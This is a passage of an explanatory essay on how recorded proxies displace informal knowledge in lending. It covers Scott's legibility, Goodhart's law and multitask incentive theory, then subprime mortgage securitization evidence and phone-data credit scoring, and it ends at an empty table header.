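# How automated decisions favour recorded signals over informal knowledge: evidence from credit, land titling and microfinance

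## Legibility, proxies and informal knowledge

Legibility is how easily a distant decision-maker can understand a person, place or practice from standardized records. The political scientist James C. Scott gave the word this meaning in *Seeing Like a State* (1998), a study of how governments mapped, counted and renamed the people they ruled, and why some of their most ambitious schemes failed. Much the same problem now arises in credit, welfare, land administration and hiring. A bank that scores applicants by formula relies on a database that usually has no field for what a neighbour, village elder or loan officer knows about them, so that knowledge has little or no influence on the decision. Applicants learn which entries count, and many change their behaviour in response.

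Scott opens with German forestry. In the late eighteenth century, officials in Prussia and Saxony wanted to know how much timber a forest would yield, and foresters drew up tables giving the volume of wood in a standard tree of each size and age. Their successors cleared whole forests and replanted them to fit the tables, with straight rows of a single species, often Norway spruce, all of one age. The first crop grew well, but yields fell by roughly 20 to 30 percent over two or three generations of pure spruce. Scott attributes the decline largely to the loss of the undergrowth, insects and fungi that had kept the soil fertile. Peasants had lost their fodder, thatch, medicinal plants and game long before yields fell.

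The tables left out nearly everything in the forest except saleable wood. This did no damage until officials who had the power remade the forest to match the tables. Scott finds the same sequence in permanent surnames, street grids and land registers.

Scott calls the knowledge that such schemes tend to leave out metis, a Greek term he uses for practical knowledge that people acquire by doing a thing in a particular place. One of his examples is the advice that Squanto, a Native American, reportedly gave settlers in New England to plant maize when the oak leaves are the size of a squirrel's ear. An almanac's planting date suits one district in an average year, whereas the oak leaves also reflect a late spring or a cold valley, though only someone who is there can see them. Scott also argues that formal systems depend on this kind of knowledge, although it goes unacknowledged. For example,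 when Parisian taxi drivers want to protest, they bring traffic to a halt by following every traffic regulation exactly.

In lending and land, the informal knowledge that matters is broader than metis, which is mostly skill. It is whatever people know from experience and acquaintance but have not put into a standard record, including plain facts such as which brother actually farms the lower field.

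### Targets, proxies and Goodhart's law

A target is the outcome a decision-maker wants, such as repayment, secure use of land or good work. Targets are hard to observe, often because they lie in the future, so decision-makers use a proxy, a recorded quantity that stands in for the target. A credit score is a proxy for repayment, just as cubic metres of spruce were a proxy for the worth of a forest.

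Research on lending divides information about borrowers into hard and soft. Hard information consists of facts, such as a bank balance, that a lender can record and send to someone who can check them without having met the borrower. Soft information consists of judgements and observations that a third party cannot verify. A loan officer's note that a borrower is "honest, and her sons will help her" is still soft after it is typed into a file, because nobody at head office can tell whether it is true. Stein, a financial economist, traces the idea to Friedrich Hayek, who argued in a 1945 essay on the use of knowledge in society that central planners could never collect what people on the spot know about their own circumstances.

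The best-known warning about proxies comes from the British economist Charles Goodhart, who was writing about monetary policy in 1975. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, report his original claim that a reliable statistical pattern "will tend to collapse" when the authorities start using it to control things. *Goodhart's law* now usually means the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's simpler version, which *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) also cites: a measure stops being a good measure once people start aiming at it. The social scientist Donald Campbell proposed a similar idea, arguably before Goodhart. Campbell's law holds that the more weight institutions put on a quantitative indicator, the more people will corrupt it, and the more it will distort the process it was supposed to monitor.

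Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four ways in which a measure can diverge from a goal, and the differences matter because only some involve anyone behaving badly. Suppose a credit score equals an applicant's true reliability plus random error. A lender who accepts only the highest scorers picks reliable people, but also people whose error happened to raise their scores, so the group will repay less well than its scores imply. The high scorers are still better risks than the rest. Manheim and Garrabrant call this *regressional* Goodhart and hold that it affects every inexact measure. In the *extremal* version, a relationship seen in ordinary cases fails far outside the observed range. In the *causal* version, the decision-maker's own intervention breaks the link between measure and goal. For example, a developer who chooses windy sites and then fills them with windmills changes the wind.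 The *adversarial* version requires a second party with different goals. In the standard illustration, which may be legend, British authorities in India paid a bounty for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect it.

### What records do to informal knowledge

Basing decisions on records can affect informal knowledge in three distinct ways, and evidence of one does not establish the others.

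A decision-maker may ignore evidence that is not in the record. This doesn't change anyone's behaviour, and the neighbours still know what they knew. It does make the forecast worse if the missing evidence would have improved it, which is not always the case. Researchers can test this directly by adding the informal knowledge to the formula and checking whether the predictions improve.

People may also change what the record contains. A borrower who learns that a lender counts phone top-ups can buy airtime more often. This is manipulation if her chance of repaying stays the same. A change in behaviour that also makes repayment more likely, as paying down a card balance might, is improvement. Many formal models describe how people respond to a scoring rule. Evidence of either response would combine a shift in the record after people learn the rule with an independent measure of the outcome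 the rule is meant to predict, such as repayment.

Finally, people may stop gathering informal knowledge or passing it on. Gathering it takes work, and a loan officer has less reason to visit a shop if nobody with authority to lend will listen to what she learned there. *Information Production and Capital Allocation* (Stein 2002) makes a closely related point, that large hierarchical firms have the advantage when staff can easily turn what they know into hard information. This is probably the hardest effect to detect and reverse. A lender who has been ignoring the neighbours can start asking them, but they will have nothing to report if they have stopped keeping track of one another's debts.

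### How rewarding a proxy reduces what it omits

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) begins with a dispute over paying teachers by their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected the bonus to make teachers work harder. Opponents expected teachers to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing to drill the basic skills on the test. In the paper's model, an agent divides effort among several tasks, but the employer can measure only some of them. Effort on one task typically makes it harder to put effort into the others, so a bonus both motivates work and shifts attention toward the tasks the employer can measure.

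An example shows how large the effect can be. A teacher divides ten hours between $r$ hours of recorded work (drilling for the test) and $u$ hours of unrecorded work (discussion, comments on drafts). Let the true value of the teaching be $\sqrt{r \times u}$, so each kind of work is worth little without the other.

| Recorded hours $r$ | Unrecorded hours $u$ | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 4 |
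| 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 8 | 2 | 4 |
| 9 | 1 | 3 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 |

An even split gives a value of 5, and an 8/2 split gives 4. If the school rewards only $r$ and the teacher responds fully, all ten hours go into $r$ and the value is 0.

In the table, a teacher who starts with two recorded hours produces more value when pressed to record more, up to the even split. After that, each extra recorded hour reduces value by more than the one before, and the last hour alone reduces it by 3. Suppose an inspector had gathered data before the bonus existed, from teachers who all spent five hours or fewer on recorded work. In those data, more recorded work always goes with more value, so the inspector would recommend the bonus in good faith. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes the general point that a positive correlation between a measure and a goal does not establish that the policy which maximizes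 the measure also maximizes the goal.

Holmstrom and Milgrom prove a similar result about home remodelling. A homeowner can measure whether the contractor finishes on time, but not his courtesy, his attention to detail or whether he gives good advice, and without those the job is worthless to her. The contractor will put in a certain amount of effort without any bonus and does not mind how he divides it. Under these assumptions, the best linear contract is a fixed fee, even if he is indifferent to risk. Any bonus for punctuality, however small, would lead him to put all his effort into punctuality, because only that effort earns him extra.

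The proof depends on the contractor being willing to do some work without a bonus. Otherwise the fixed fee would be useless too, so the case for weak incentives is only as strong as people's willingness to do the unmeasured work anyway. Actual contracts give the theory some support. Completion clauses are common in commercial construction, where buyers can specify and monitor quality, and surprisingly rare in home remodelling. But Holmstrom and Milgrom also mention another plausible explanation, that homeowners keep changing the design, which would void the clause.

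Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, prove a more general version of the result. A person cares about $L$ attributes and gives a machine an objective that includes only $J$ of them, with $J$ smaller than $L$. Resources are limited, so past some point raising one attribute means lowering another. If the machine's optimization settles, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible value. This is because, if an omitted attribute were still above its minimum, the machine could lower it a little, spend the freed resources on an included attribute, and score higher, so the optimization would not have settled.

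An attribute can fall to its minimum without causing disaster, and the main theorem gives the conditions under which disaster follows. Roughly, pushing the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or undesirable, and at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall very low. Sustained optimization of a fixed, incomplete objective will then bring total value below any given level, provided that attribute's minimum is low enough.

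Their example is a website that ranks content. The designers care about ad revenue, quality of engagement, diversity and community well-being. Total value is the sum of the four, and their squares can add up to at most 100. The highest possible total is 20, with each set to 5. Suppose the designers can measure only revenue and engagement quality, and push those two as high as they can. Each reaches about 7.1, the other two fall to zero, and the total is about 14. This loss is much smaller than in the teacher's case because value here is a sum, so revenue is still worth having without well-being, whereas the teacher's recorded work was worthless on its own. Only evidence can show which case a given loan or land programme resembles.

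*The Real Costs of Financial Efficiency When Some Information Is Soft* models a similar problem in corporate accounting. In the model, a firm that discloses more hard information, such as earnings, lowers its cost of capital, but its manager then cuts intangible investment to make earnings look better.

### When the harm disappears

Suppose each hour the teacher spends drilling also produces half an hour's worth of the unrecorded good, perhaps because pupils with a larger vocabulary write better essays. Ten hours of drilling then give $\sqrt{10 \times 5}$, about 7.1, more than any other split, so paying for $r$ alone is the best policy. If the spillover is only a fifth of an hour, paying for $r$ alone gives about 4.5, while the best split gives about 5.6. A school might well accept that loss for the sake of a simple rule.

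Holmstrom and Milgrom get a similar result from the cost side. In their formula the best bonus for the measured task is proportional to

$$B_1 - B_2\,\frac{C_{12}}{C_{22}}$$

with a further adjustment for risk and measurement error. $B_1$ and $B_2$ are the values of a little more effort on the measured and the unmeasured task. $C_{12}$ is how much effort on one raises the marginal cost of effort on the other, and $C_{22}$ is how quickly unmeasured effort becomes more costly as the agent does more of it. When the tasks compete for time, $C_{12}$ is positive and the bonus should shrink, in some cases below zero. When doing one makes the other easier, $C_{12}$ is negative, and the employer should pay *more* for the measured task than if the unmeasured one did not exist.

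Organizations can also protect what they don't measure. The school in the example could set aside five hours for discussion in the timetable and reward results only in the other five. Holmstrom and Milgrom recommend grouping the easily measured tasks into one job and the rest into another, with strong incentives only in the first. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that if the omitted attributes stay constant, every gain in a suitably chosen proxy is a gain in true value, though they concede that it is hard to hold many unlisted things constant. In their other remedy, the designer picks the attributes that matter most at the moment, lets the machine improve them a little, looks at the result and picks again. This works if the machine wastes nothing and makes changes slowly relative to how often the designer reviews them. A lender that re-estimates its formula every few months does something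 loosely similar, but only if it also checks what the formula leaves out.

The effect of pursuing a proxy also depends on how hard people pursue it. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves what it calls Goldilocks' law, which says that even among proxies carrying very little information about the true goal, some will improve on the present state of affairs if the agent pursuing them is limited enough in its abilities. The teacher moving from two recorded hours to five is an everyday example. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) adds that the outcome depends on how the errors are distributed. When the goal and error are normally distributed, selecting for ever higher scores drives the correlation between score and goal to zero, but the goal itself keeps rising, which is the "benign" form. In another scenario, the errors are heavy-tailed, so very large ones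 are fairly common, and the expected goal sinks toward zero, an instance of the "strong" form. A score that no longer predicts differences among the people it selected may therefore still have selected them well. A fall in predictive power is a reason to look for harm, but separate evidence on the target is needed to know whether any occurred.

### The case for records

Nothing so far shows that informal knowledge is better than records, and there is a serious case that for many people it is worse.

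A lender who has never met a shopkeeper can use her repayment history, whereas a loan officer's good opinion of her is of little use two towns away, and even less once the officer retires. Portable records matter most to people with the fewest connections, such as a migrant or someone whose family fell out with the village headman a generation ago. They also allow a lender to serve a district without first spending ten years getting to know it.

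People can contest recorded information. In the United States, the Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970 gives consumers the right to dispute inaccurate entries in their credit files, but there is no comparable procedure for disputing a banker's impression. An applicant rejected because of such an impression may never learn what it was, and a court or auditor cannot easily compare it with the banker's impressions of other applicants.

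Records also limit favouritism, and Scott's own history includes a good example. In early modern Europe, the size of a bushel and the custom of heaping it or levelling it off varied from place to place. This was the kind of local knowledge Scott admires, but it also let lords collect their grain rents in a larger basket. French villagers asked for uniform weights and measures in their 1789 lists of grievances. They wanted to be more legible, at least in this respect, because the alternative was to depend on the discretion of a more powerful neighbour.

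Scott grants much of this. He notes that the same simplifications can support citizenship and public welfare or help a state round up a minority. The Belfer Center's essay *Seeing Like a Data Structure* applies his critique to software and is hostile to rigid systems in general. Yet it calls the move from personal judgement to written rules and records "largely an improvement", arguing that it is better to have laws than rulers.

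False entries in a record spread as easily as true ones. The right to contest a record helps only people who know it exists, know what it contains and have time to contest it. Officials can also write favouritism into the categories, as American lenders did when they marked poor, mostly Black neighbourhoods as bad risks, a practice known as redlining.

### Classification by algorithm

Scott wrote about officials with ledgers and maps. Farrell and Fourcade (2023), in *The Moral Economy of High-Tech Modernism*, ask what changes when machine learning sorts people. Their title plays on Scott's "high modernism", the confidence of planners who thought they could redesign society on rational lines. In their view, the basic function of both bureaucracies and algorithms is to put people into categories and act on the result, but the two differ in several ways that matter for informal knowledge.

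Machine learning uses narrower categories than a census office, which keeps the same few broad classes for decades, and its categories change more often. Netflix assigns each viewer to one of more than two thousand "microcommunities", and the viewer's next choice can change the assignment or even, in principle, create a new group. Machine learning also discards less information. Farrell and Fourcade say that it takes in tacit information, sometimes with uncanny accuracy and sometimes with serious errors. This weakens the simplest reading of Scott, that formal systems discard local detail, but the problem remains because a model takes in only recorded detail. A shopkeeper's phone data may be very rich and still not show that her brother will cover her in a bad month.

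They see the larger difference between officials and algorithms in feedback. People who know the category an official has put them in can accept it, dispute it or organize against it, and the official may then redraw it. An algorithm can assign people to groups without their knowledge, record how they react and reassign them, and often the groups match no category a person would recognize. Objecting then requires a specialist, and even specialists often don't understand systems they designed.

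Farrell and Fourcade's main example is credit. Until the 1970s, American lenders routinely judged applicants by sex, race or proxies such as marital status and neighbourhood. Anyone who looked at the map could see redlining. After legislators banned categorical discrimination, individual scoring spread and gave people much less to rally against, because each applicant was scored separately. Machine learning has since added weaker signals, such as the average battery level of an applicant's phone. Farrell and Fourcade argue that racial disparities survive in such scores and are harder to see. Their essay relies on examples and does not measure how often people successfully contested the old categories. They say officials often ignored complaints, particularly from marginalized groups, so people may have found it hard to change the old system even when they could see and criticize its discrimination.

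They may also overstate how unaware people are. The Belfer Center essay describes Amazon drivers who hung smartphones in trees to trick the system, songwriters who moved the chorus earlier to suit Spotify, and a New York restaurant named Thai Food Near Me. These people didn't have the code, but they guessed part of the rule by watching what it rewarded. Secrecy offers some protection, since a borrower who doesn't know that her battery level counts cannot fake it. But she cannot object to it either, and a rival who finds out gains an advantage unrelated to repaying a loan.

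## Subprime mortgages and the information investors could not see

The American subprime mortgage boom is probably the best-studied case in which lenders may have stopped gathering informal knowledge. Subprime mortgages are home loans to people with a recent missed payment, bankruptcy or similar mark on their credit record, so a lender can learn a lot by asking them questions. But in the early 2000s lenders increasingly sold these loans to investors, who never met the borrowers and could judge a loan only by the figures attached to it.

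Securitization turns loans into securities for investors. *Mortgage Financing in the Housing Boom and Bust* (Keys, Piskorski and colleagues, 2013) describes the steps. A lender checks an applicant's credit score and finances and makes the loan. An issuer then pools many such loans and divides the future payments into slices, called tranches, which absorb losses in a fixed order. Because the lower tranches take losses first, rating agencies may give the top ones their highest grade, AAA, even when the underlying loans are risky. Investors buy the tranches, and a trustee passes the borrowers' payments on to them.

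Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two government-sponsored companies, had long securitized ordinary mortgages. They protected investors against default and made lenders follow strict guidelines. Investors in privately securitized subprime loans had neither safeguard. Subprime lending grew from $65 billion in 1995 to over $500 billion in 2006. The average time between making a loan and selling it fell from more than sixteen months in 2000 to about five months in 2006.

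Selling loans spreads risk among investors who can bear it and frees a bank's capital for new lending, some of it to people banks had turned away. The home ownership rate reached a record 69 percent in 2004.

### Why a lender who sells stops asking

The basic idea comes from Stein's 2002 paper on large and small firms. A branch manager who cannot prove her impressions of local businesses to head office cannot use them to win a bigger lending budget, so she has little reason to form them. If she can prove that her district deserves more funds, she may work harder in a big bank than in a small one, because a big bank has more money to allocate.

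Rajan, Seru and Vig (2009), in *The Failure of Models That Predict Failure*, put an outside investor in the place of head office. In their model there are safe, riskier and bad borrowers. A loan of 1 at interest rate $r$, to someone who repays with probability $\theta$, has a net value of

$$\theta(1+r)-1$$

For a bad borrower this is negative at any interest rate. Safe borrowers have other offers, so they accept only a low rate, $r_1$. Riskier borrowers will pay up to a higher rate, $r_2$, and bad borrowers will accept any rate.

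The lender sees hard information, such as a credit score, for free. A strong score justifies offering $r_1$, and a very weak one justifies refusal. For applicants in between, the lender can pay for soft information, such as an hour of a loan officer's time to find out whether the applicant's job is secure or whether an appraiser has inflated the value of the house. The lender can then offer $r_1$ to safe borrowers who would have turned down $r_2$, and refuse bad borrowers. Microfinance loan officers gather the same sort of knowledge.

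The lender then sells each loan with probability $\alpha$. Investors see the score and the interest rate but cannot check the soft information. If they paid as though the lender had refused bad applicants, the lender could lend to bad applicants too and collect the same price. Investors expect this, so they pay less to allow for bad borrowers in the pool. A lender that is certain to sell a loan therefore gains nothing from knowing whether the applicant is bad, and won't pay to find out.

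Rajan and colleagues prove that efficient screening is an equilibrium only when $\alpha$, the share of loans the lender sells, is below a certain level, and that lending on hard information alone is an equilibrium only when $\alpha$ is above a certain level. If the lender keeps every loan, only the first outcome is possible, and if it sells every loan, only the second. Investors in the model anticipate the lack of screening and pay less for the loans. Safe borrowers with mediocre scores are worse off without screening, because an interview would have got them the low rate. The lender instead offers everyone with that score the higher rate $r_2$, which the safe borrowers refuse.

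An example with invented numbers shows the effect on a statistical forecast. A hundred applicants with the same score want loans of $200,000. Eighty will always repay and twenty will always default. A lender that interviews everyone detects 15 of the 20 and lends to the other 85 applicants. Five of them default, a rate of 5.9 percent. Each interview costs $1,500, and each default costs whoever holds the loan $40,000. The interviews cost $150,000 and prevent $600,000 of losses, so a lender that keeps its loans will interview applicants. A lender that expects to sell more than three quarters of its loans would avoid less than $150,000 of its own losses by interviewing, so it stops. It lends to all 100 applicants, and 20 default.

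A statistician using data from the first period would estimate that people with this score default 5.9 percent of the time. The statistician's model would still predict 5.9 percent in the second period, when the true rate is 20 percent. The applicants and their scores are the same in both periods. More data from the first period would only make the statistician more confident in the wrong estimate.

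Economists call this problem the Lucas critique. Robert Lucas argued in 1976 that a statistical relationship estimated under one macroeconomic policy may not hold under another, because people adjust their behaviour to the policy. In the mortgage market, the relevant change was that lenders sold a growing share of their loans.

### Testing the model on 2.9 million loans

Rajan and colleagues tested the theory on about 2.9 million securitized subprime loans made between 1997 and 2006. Over that period the share of new subprime loans that lenders securitized rose from about 30 percent to almost 85 percent. The hard information was the FICO score, a standard American credit score based on borrowing history, not income or assets, and the loan-to-value ratio, which is the loan as a percentage of the home's value.

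If lenders were using less soft information, these two figures should explain more of the variation in interest rates. They explained 3 percent of it in 1997 and almost 50 percent in 2006. A later version of the study, which Keys and colleagues cite in their 2013 survey, gives 9 percent for 1997 to 2000 combined and 46 percent for 2006. The spread of interest rates among people with the same score also narrowed, about three times as fast for scores below 600 as for higher ones. This is evidence against one rival explanation, that cheaper funding led lenders to accept riskier borrowers knowingly, because lenders who could still tell the risks apart would have charged a wider range of rates.

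In their main test, Rajan and colleagues fitted a default model to loans from 1997 to 2000, using the credit score, loan-to-value ratio, interest rate and other recorded terms. They then used the model to predict which later loans would default within two years.

| Year of loan | Predicted defaults (%) | Actual defaults (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 12.0 | 16.0 |
| 2002 | 9.4 | 14.1 |
| 2003 | 6.9 | 11.9 |
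| 2004 | 6.1 | 13.9 |
| 2005 | 6.4 | 21.1 |
| 2006 | 7.7 | 33.2 |

The model predicted too few defaults in every year, and the error grew as lenders sold more of their loans. It was also larger for borrowers with low credit scores and high loan-to-value ratios, the borrowers a lender would learn most about from soft information.

Soft information should matter more when a loan has less documentation. On a full-documentation loan the borrower proves income and assets, whereas on a low-documentation loan the lender has no proof of income and sometimes none of assets. When refitted each year on all earlier loans, the model underpredicted defaults on 2006 loans by 20.1 percentage points for low-documentation borrowers and 9.8 points for full-documentation borrowers. The two groups lived largely in the same postal districts, so differences in local house prices are unlikely to explain the gap.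 But there was no significant gap for loans from 2001 and 2002, when lenders were already selling many more loans than before. The error of almost ten points on fully documented loans also suggests that something besides lost soft information contributed.

As a placebo test, Rajan and colleagues repeated the exercise within the early period, when lenders kept most of their loans. They predicted defaults on low-documentation loans from 1999 and 2000 using only data from earlier loans. The average error was about one percentage point and not significantly different from zero.

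Falling house prices are the obvious alternative explanation for the model's errors. A borrower who loses her job can sell the house and repay the loan if its price has risen, but not if it has fallen below what she owes. Rajan and colleagues therefore gave the model the actual change in house prices in each state over the two years after each loan, which no forecaster at the time could have known. In the version of the model refitted each year, this reduced the error on 2005 loans from 8.3 to 4.9 points and on 2006 loans from 15.1 to 6.1, leaving roughly half the error in those two years. The adjustment made little difference for loans from 2001 to 2004.

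### The dispute over the 620 cutoff

These results compare different years, and much besides securitization changed between 1997 and 2006. *Did Securitization Lead to Lax Screening?* (Keys, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2008) compares loans made in the same years. In the 1990s Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac had cautioned against lending to people with FICO scores below 620, and private investors adopted the same cutoff. A lender could therefore sell a loan more easily if the borrower scored 621 than if she scored 619, although the two borrowers were practically identical. If lenders are less careful with loans they can easily sell, the borrowers who scored 621 should default more often.

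Among low-documentation loans from 2001 to 2006, investors held more than twice as many just above the credit-score cutoff as just below it. The default rate was also roughly 0.5 to 1 percentage point higher just above the cutoff, compared with an average of 5 percent. Full-documentation loans had a similar cutoff at 600, with twice as many securitized loans above it as below, but no significant difference in defaults. Keys and colleagues concluded that lenders had screened borrowers less carefully where soft information mattered because the loans were easier to sell.

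In *Securitization and Moral Hazard*, a 2011 working paper, Bubb and Kaufman argue instead that lenders took the cutoff directly from Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac's guidelines, often because it was built into their underwriting software, and examined applicants below 620 more closely whether or not they meant to sell the loan. The jump in defaults would then result from this closer examination and would not be evidence about securitization. They also point out that the main data in the earlier study contained only loans that lenders had sold, so the doubling of sold loans above the cutoff might only reflect a doubling of all loans. In data that included loans lenders kept, Bubb and Kaufman found jumps in lending and defaults at 620, but no jump in the share of loans sold.

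Keys, Seru and Vig (2012), in *Lender Screening and the Role of Securitization*, defended the original result for low-documentation subprime loans. They argued that Bubb and Kaufman had missed the jump in loan sales at a credit score of 620 because they combined loans bound for private investors with loans bound for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. Among low-documentation loans bound for private investors, they found that lenders sold a larger share of those above 620 and sold them more than a month faster.

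Bubb and Kaufman reply that the two markets overlapped. At least 18 percent of the loans in their main 2003 to 2007 sample belonged to both kinds of buyer at different times. They also examined "jumbo" mortgages, which are too large for Fannie Mae or Freddie Mac to buy, so the two markets can't be confused. Defaults on these loans also jumped at the cutoff, but the share sold did not. They object to studying low-documentation loans alone, because how much paperwork a lender demands is part of screening.

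The two sides also disagree about a natural experiment. Georgia and New Jersey passed laws against predatory lending in 2002 and 2003 and later weakened them. Keys and colleagues report that the differences at a credit score of 620 shrank while the laws were in force and then returned, as they would if ease of sale had caused them. Bubb and Kaufman respond that the laws restricted risky lending directly and had no effect on the share of loans sold.

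The jumbo result in particular makes the 620 comparison weak evidence against securitization. But both sides accept that lenders looked less carefully at applicants just above the cutoff, and that those loans defaulted more often. On either account, lenders who looked more closely below 620 caught risks that the score had missed. This is evidence that soft information had predictive value, whatever led lenders to stop collecting it.

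### False and missing entries

Some of the hard information was false. Low-documentation mortgages became known as "liar's loans" because borrowers or brokers could state an income that nobody checked. The economists Atif Mian and Amir Sufi later compared the incomes home buyers stated on mortgage applications with the incomes people in the same postal districts reported to the tax authorities. Between 2002 and 2005, stated incomes outgrew tax-reported incomes most in poorer districts with low credit scores, where mortgage lending was also expanding fastest. Piskorski, Seru and Witkin (2013), in *Asset Quality Misrepresentation by Financial Intermediaries*, checked what sellers told investors against credit bureau records. About one loan in ten had a false entry about whether the borrower would live in the house or whether the house had a second mortgage.

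The default model of Rajan and colleagues did not use income, so false incomes could not have distorted its predictions directly. But a false income can lead a lender to approve someone it would otherwise have refused. Defaults at a given score then rise, as they would if lenders had stopped interviewing applicants. False incomes and the loss of interviews are hard to separate as explanations, because a lender that expected to bear the loss would also have had good reason to ask for a payslip.

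Borrowers might also have manipulated their credit scores. If so, the scores should have dropped back soon after the loan. Rajan and colleagues tracked scores after the loans were made and found that such drops were more common among borrowers with high scores, but the prediction errors were larger for those with low scores. Drops were equally common for loans with full and low documentation. Score manipulation therefore probably explains little of the pattern.

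In other cases the lender had the relevant facts but did not pass them on. At one large subprime lender, which later went bankrupt, loans to borrowers with credit scores just above 620 included more self-employed people than loans to those just below. These borrowers were probably riskier, because self-employed people have less predictable incomes. The lender recorded their employment in its own database but, according to Keys and colleagues, did not report it to investors.

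Default data look much the same whether a lender never interviewed an applicant or interviewed him, learned that he was about to lose his job, and lent anyway because it would soon sell the loan. This complicates the claim that lenders stopped gathering soft information. Rajan, Seru and Vig's *The failure of models that predict failure* (2015) describes the problem in terms of which variables lenders reported to investors. That description covers both possibilities, and it fits the evidence better than the narrower claim that lenders no longer knew their borrowers.

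### How much did securitization explain?

Default models can fail even without securitization. Kiefer and Mayock (2020), in *Why Do Models That Predict Failure Fail?*, tested standard statistical models and a machine-learning method, the random forest, on mortgages from 2004 to 2016. Both could be very inaccurate on loans from years other than those they were fitted to, including loans made after 2008, when private securitization had almost disappeared. Kiefer and Mayock attribute this to changes over time in how the facts on a loan application relate to later events that trigger default, such as a fall in house prices. Fitting the models to data from both good and bad years generally made the standard model more stable but did little for the random forest.

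A failed forecast is therefore weak evidence that anyone lost soft information. The stronger evidence is that the errors were largest for borrowers with low credit scores and little documentation. But low-documentation borrowers may simply have been more exposed to the downturn. Rajan and colleagues still found larger errors for these borrowers after adjusting for house prices within each group, though house prices are only one part of a downturn.

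Foote, Gerardi and Willen (2012) argue in *Why Did So Many People Make So Many Ex Post Bad Decisions?* that people on all sides made reasonable decisions given far too optimistic beliefs about house prices. They reject the popular story that financial insiders caused the crisis by deceiving borrowers and investors. Lenders may still have screened less, since a lender who expects prices to keep rising has less reason to worry about who the borrower is, but on this account weaker screening is unlikely to have been the main cause of the crisis.

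The investors in the model foresee worse loans and pay less for them. In practice, rating agencies do not seem to have adjusted much. The lower tranches that protected AAA investors from losses should have been thicker in pools where the default model made the largest errors, but Rajan and colleagues found almost no relationship between tranche thickness and those errors. In November 2007, with the crisis under way, Standard & Poor's raised its predicted defaults on loans without documentation by about 60 percent.

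Errors were smallest where borrowers had documented the most, so the evidence does not imply that lenders should have relied less on records. One remedy is to require proof of income, which turns more soft information into hard information. Better use of records can also help borrowers directly. Einav, Jenkins and Levin studied a subprime car lender and found that the lender raised its profits by refusing the riskiest applicants and offering the safest ones better terms.

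The other remedy is to make sellers keep some of the risk. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 generally requires lenders or securitizers to retain a 5 percent interest in the mortgages they securitize. The effect depends on which 5 percent they keep. In the example above, a lender that kept 5 percent of every loan would save only $30,000 by interviewing, far less than the $150,000 cost. If it instead kept a bottom tranche worth 5 percent of the pool, about $1 million, it would bear all the losses in the example. Interviewing would then save it the full $600,000, so it would go back to doing it.

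## Credit scores built from phone and payment records

Subprime mortgage lenders had a credit score for nearly every applicant, but many people have no score or only a thin file, a credit record with too few entries to support a reliable score. *Invisible Primes* (Di Maggio, Ratnadiwakara and Carmichael, 2022) cites an industry count of 25 million Americans with no credit file and 28 million more whose files contain too little to score. *Cracking the Credit Code* (2026), a survey by the IFC, the World Bank Group's private-sector arm, puts the number of people worldwide without an adequate credit history at 3 billion.

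A lender could interview people who have no loan history or ask their neighbours about them, but that costs too much for a loan of five or fifty dollars. Since the early 2010s, many lenders have instead used alternative credit data, which means records other than conventional loan histories. Examples include call logs, mobile payments, bank cash flow and the make of a phone. These data let lenders assess far more people from a distance. They also mean that everyday behaviour, such as when someone shops or who shares her phone, may affect whether she can borrow.

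### How lenders train and test a score

To build a credit score, a lender starts with loans that have already ended. For each borrower, it gathers what it could have known when it made the loan, and whether the borrower repaid. A statistical procedure finds the combination of facts that best separates borrowers who repaid from those who defaulted, and the lender applies the resulting formula to new applicants.

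Raw phone records need a lot of preparation before they can be used to score credit. A phone company's log lists calls and texts by time, length and location, and a single call reveals almost nothing about credit. In *Behavior Revealed in Mobile Phone Usage Predicts Credit Repayment*, Björkegren and Grissen (2019) turned such logs into about 5,500 indicators with some plausible link to repayment. For example, phone use that repeats every month may point to a salary. Someone whose calls are returned may have stronger social connections, which her neighbours would know about without a log.

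When a lender tests thousands of indicators, some will match repayment by chance, so it has to check the formula on borrowers whose data it did not use to fit the formula. The usual measure of success is the AUC ("area under the curve"), the probability that the score ranks a randomly chosen repayer above a randomly chosen defaulter. Guessing gives 50 percent and a perfect ranking gives 100 percent. Suppose three borrowers with scores of 90, 80 and 60 repaid, and two with scores of 70 and 40 defaulted. The repayer has the higher score in five of the six possible pairs of a repayer and a defaulter, so the AUC is 5/6, or 83 percent. Lenders often accept 60 percent when they have little information and aim for 70 percent or more when they have plenty.

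The AUC measures only how well the scores rank borrowers. If a recession doubled every borrower's risk of default, the ranking could stay the same and the AUC could barely change, while the lender's losses doubled. The mortgage model that badly underpredicted defaults on 2006 loans might still have ranked borrowers fairly well.

Lenders also see repayment only from the people they lent to, so a selective lender cannot easily test a rule that would have accepted applicants it refused. Björkegren and Grissen call this the "missing labels" problem.

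### Early tests of the new data

Berg, Burg and colleagues (2018), in *On the Rise of FinTechs*, studied 270,399 purchases from a German online furniture shop in 2015 and 2016. The shop delivered first and gave customers 14 days to pay, so each sale was in effect a small loan. Customers who still hadn't paid after three reminders counted as defaulters. The shop had a credit bureau score and ten facts that any website can collect for almost nothing, including the customer's device, email provider, time of purchase and whether she typed her name without capitals.

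These facts predicted default surprisingly well. Among customers with a bureau score, 0.9 percent defaulted overall, compared with 0.5 percent of those with a T-Online email address, which comes with a fairly expensive German internet package, and 2.0 percent of those with a Yahoo address. Of the few who mistyped their email address, 5.1 percent defaulted. Berg and colleagues interpret some of these facts as signs of income and others as signs of character, such as self-control. Owners of Apple phones defaulted less often than owners of Android phones, probably in part because they were richer, so a score that uses the device indirectly favours wealthier customers.

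Björkegren and Grissen worked with a phone company in a middle-income South American country where 34 percent of adults had a bank account but 89 percent of households had a mobile phone. The company moved 7,068 customers from prepaid to monthly billing, which gave each about $30 of credit. It wanted to learn who would pay, so it accepted people with bad or no credit records, which greatly reduced the missing-labels problem. Eleven percent of the customers defaulted.

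| Borrowers | AUC from credit bureau data (%) | AUC from website or phone data (%) |
|---|---|---|
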